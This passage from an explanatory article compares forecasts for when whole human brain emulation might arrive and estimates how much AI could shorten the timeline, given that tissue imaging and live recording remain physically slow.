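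An older forecast shows how much such a date depends on its assumptions. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each used random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, the year serious work on scanning begins, and the time needed to develop scanners and to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. The emulation arrived once the project could afford enough computing power and both the scanners and the modelling method were ready.

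In the simulated futures where Sandberg's model produced a brain emulation, half had it by 2064 and only 2.4 percent had it before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough. If those count as failures, the date by which emulation has an even chance of arriving moves to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg also assumed that the brain is computable and that scans can capture what matters, and he warned that the result mostly combined his own guesses. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the successful futures, but emulation researchers now worry much more about a shortage of biological data.

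| Forecast | Date | What would exist | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as quoted by Linden | Late 2030s | An upload of one person | Exponential progress continues |
| Denk, 2015 | About 2055 | A digital replica of one person's mind | Engineers might manage it |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Even odds by 2064 | A working model of a whole human brain | Emulation is possible |
| Survey, 2024 | Even odds by 2125 | A digital brain that behaves like the original | None, since participants could answer "Never" |
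| Schons and the Allen Institute, 2026 | A few decades | A digital brain that works like a human one | Enormous investment |

The survey and the two forecasts of 2026 differ partly because they use different definitions of success. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose work the Allen Institute was describing, explicitly leave out questions about preserving personality. A team could build an emulation of a generic human brain by combining one donor's wiring with recordings and cell measurements from many other people. Such an emulation could be excellent for testing drugs without having any particular person's memories. The survey's definition is stricter because it requires the digital brain to be indistinguishable from the particular brain it copies.

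Kurzweil's upload must meet a still stricter standard because it has to preserve a particular person. It would also need something to see, hear and feel. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes an essay that lists what a simulated body would have to supply, including a heart rate and a daily rhythm.

Funding explains some of the remaining difference between the forecasts. The Allen Institute says a human emulation would take an unprecedented financial commitment and something like an entire data centre. Its "few decades" is best read as a forecast of what a well-funded effort could achieve. Survey participants had to predict when an emulation will exist, so they also had to guess whether anyone would pay for it.

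Emulation researchers follow the new tools closely, but most of them chose the field because they thought it could succeed. The survey participants had less of a stake in emulation, but many had probably never tried to forecast it before. Their answers do not show that scientists in general see human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if," although they come closer to that view than critics might expect. Only 10.3 percent put the chance of ever achieving it below 10 percent.

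Work on emulating small animals will show within a decade or so which group judges progress better. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade. The survey's date for a 50% chance of emulating a worm, a much simpler animal, is 2045. A fly emulation that passed strict tests in the early 2030s would suggest that the survey participants had been too pessimistic about small brains. It would be weaker evidence about the date for a human emulation, because a human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's.

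### Which parts of the work AI can speed up

The survey closed seven months before Google released PATHFINDER, and long before AI agents were completing much research unaided. Its participants could not have taken either into account, though by late 2024 they knew that AI was improving quickly and may have allowed for further progress. AI forecasters have mostly underestimated that progress. How outdated the survey is depends on which parts of the work on brain emulation AI can do.

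AI helps most with tracing and proofreading. People spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron they proofread in the Harvard sample of human cortex. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of work for 150 million people. Proofreading suits AI because it is done entirely on a computer and AI can learn from the neurons people have already corrected. PATHFINDER has cut the labour a great deal, and better software could plausibly remove nearly all of it.

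AI's effect on model fitting is less clear. Fitting means adjusting a digital brain until its activity matches that of the real one. AI can write the software and try far more settings than a person could, but Schons thinks the main problem is a lack of data. He compares learning from today's recordings to learning from a book when you have only one random page, with just the first part of each sentence and gaps even in those. In this analogy, a more capable AI could fill in more of the missing words correctly but still couldn't work out what was on the other pages.

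The largest gap concerns learning. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, most digital brains so far have fixed synapses and can behave plausibly for minutes at most. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers would ideally compare the same synapse before and after hours or days of activity. But a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so they can scan each synapse only once.

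The analysis proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and preserving them at different moments to see what changed. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost around $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and better software does not shorten that time.

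Small errors in these rules might do more harm than some errors in the wiring. People can often still think and speak after losing a good deal of brain tissue, whereas small chemical changes, such as those from antidepressants or lack of sleep, can alter mood and memory. An upload with inaccurate rules could start out as a recognisable copy and gradually become less like the original, much as a person's character can change with long-term drug use.

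AI could also choose better experiments, which is the most promising way for it to speed up laboratory work because one well-chosen experiment can replace several poor ones. Halving the number of recordings that modellers need would save as much time as doubling the speed of the equipment. No one has yet measured such a saving in brain research, and the closest figures come from AI companies.

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate, to 46 percent, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). When OpenAI asked its researchers a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the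 agents.

These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the same data to argue that benchmarks make agents look far more independent than they are. He calculates that, for an 80 percent chance of success, forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents complete in practice, and 41 times as long as Google's do.

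Even taken at face value, 46 percent implies a limited speedup. If agents did that share of a researcher's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would finish only 1.85 times as fast. The gain rises steeply as the share nears 100 percent, so the recent rate of improvement matters more than the current level. But all of this work is done on computers. An agent can analyse a maze experiment overnight, but it can't shorten the time a mouse takes to learn the maze.

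Imaging, by contrast, is limited more by money and manufacturing than by ingenuity, because laboratories can finish sooner by running more microscopes at once. The 2026 analysis estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would require 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Each cubic millimetre of tissue would take four or five days to prepare, mostly because gels need time to set and stains need time to soak in. More workers could prepare more blocks at once, but each block would still take just as long.

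Recording from living brains is the hardest part to speed up, because the main obstacles are physical. AI might design better sensors, or learn to infer neural activity from brain structure well enough that researchers need fewer recordings. They would still need some recordings from living animals to check the inferences.

### A tenfold speed-up in part of the work

A simple calculation shows how much the slow stages matter. Suppose a human emulation would take 100 years of work from 2025, which matches the survey's median date, and that the stages happen one after another. Suppose also that AI makes the first two stages ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the others. The division of the 100 years into stages below is invented for illustration.

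| Stage | Years without the speed-up | Years with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading | 20 | 2 |
| Designing experiments and fitting models | 40 | 4 |
| Preparing and imaging tissue | 15 | 15 |
| Recording living brains and testing the emulation | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The project finishes in 2071 instead of 2125, 54 years sooner. AI speeds up most of the work tenfold, but the whole project is only 2.2 times as fast because the two physical stages still take 40 years. Even if AI did the other stages instantly, the project would end in 2065, only six years earlier. Doubling the speed of the physical stages, while keeping the tenfold speed-up elsewhere, would save 20 years, cutting the total to 26 years and moving the end date to 2051.

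The date depends heavily on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *f* of the 100 years of work ten times as fast, the project takes 100 × (1 − *f* + *f*/10) years. With *f* at 30 percent, the project takes 73 years and produces an emulation in 2098. With *f* at 90 percent, it takes 19 years and produces one in 2044, just before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Someone who accepts the survey's median can still defend a date in the 2040s, but only by arguing that AI will greatly speed up nearly everything, including most of the laboratory work.

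The calculation could overstate or understate the time AI would save. Stages often overlap, and faster tracing saves no time if the images aren't ready. Participants may also have assumed some help from AI when they gave their dates, in which case the calculation counts that help twice. But they may also have expected the project to go unfunded for much of the century before 2125. AI could shorten that wait by making the research cheaper or its backers richer, even if no laboratory step got faster.

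### If AI could do all the thinking

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that AI can already do every kind of intellectual work better than people, and estimates that a human emulation would still take about a year or more. Researchers would first have to work out the rules by which neurons and synapses change, then test them in a complete mouse emulation before scanning a human brain, because the scan destroys the brain. A very optimistic estimate is six months in total, assuming everything works the first time and researchers have roughly $10 billion of equipment.

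That is far shorter than the 40 years of physical work in the example. The analysis assumes that with enough money, most of those years can be eliminated by running thousands of microscopes and experiments in parallel, and that simulations can replace many of the experiments. It is better read as an estimate of the shortest possible time than as a forecast. The author produced its rough cost calculations largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and nobody has tested the central assumption that a single well-funded campaign can work out the rules of learning.

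Still, it seriously challenges anyone who treats 2125 as a safe date. Its author expects AI at that level within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If that is right, and the physical work takes ten years instead of one, a human emulation would be possible in the 2040s because superhuman AI would arrive first and do much of the science, which is roughly the reason Kurzweil now gives.

It is less certain that anyone would build one. The analysis estimates that one human emulation would occupy about 20,000 high-end AI processors and cost about $40,000 per hour to run, while other AI systems could by then do the same intellectual work for a tiny fraction of the price. AI good enough to make emulation feasible would therefore also remove the commercial reason for it. The project would then depend on people who wanted an emulation to study the brain, treat its diseases or go on living.
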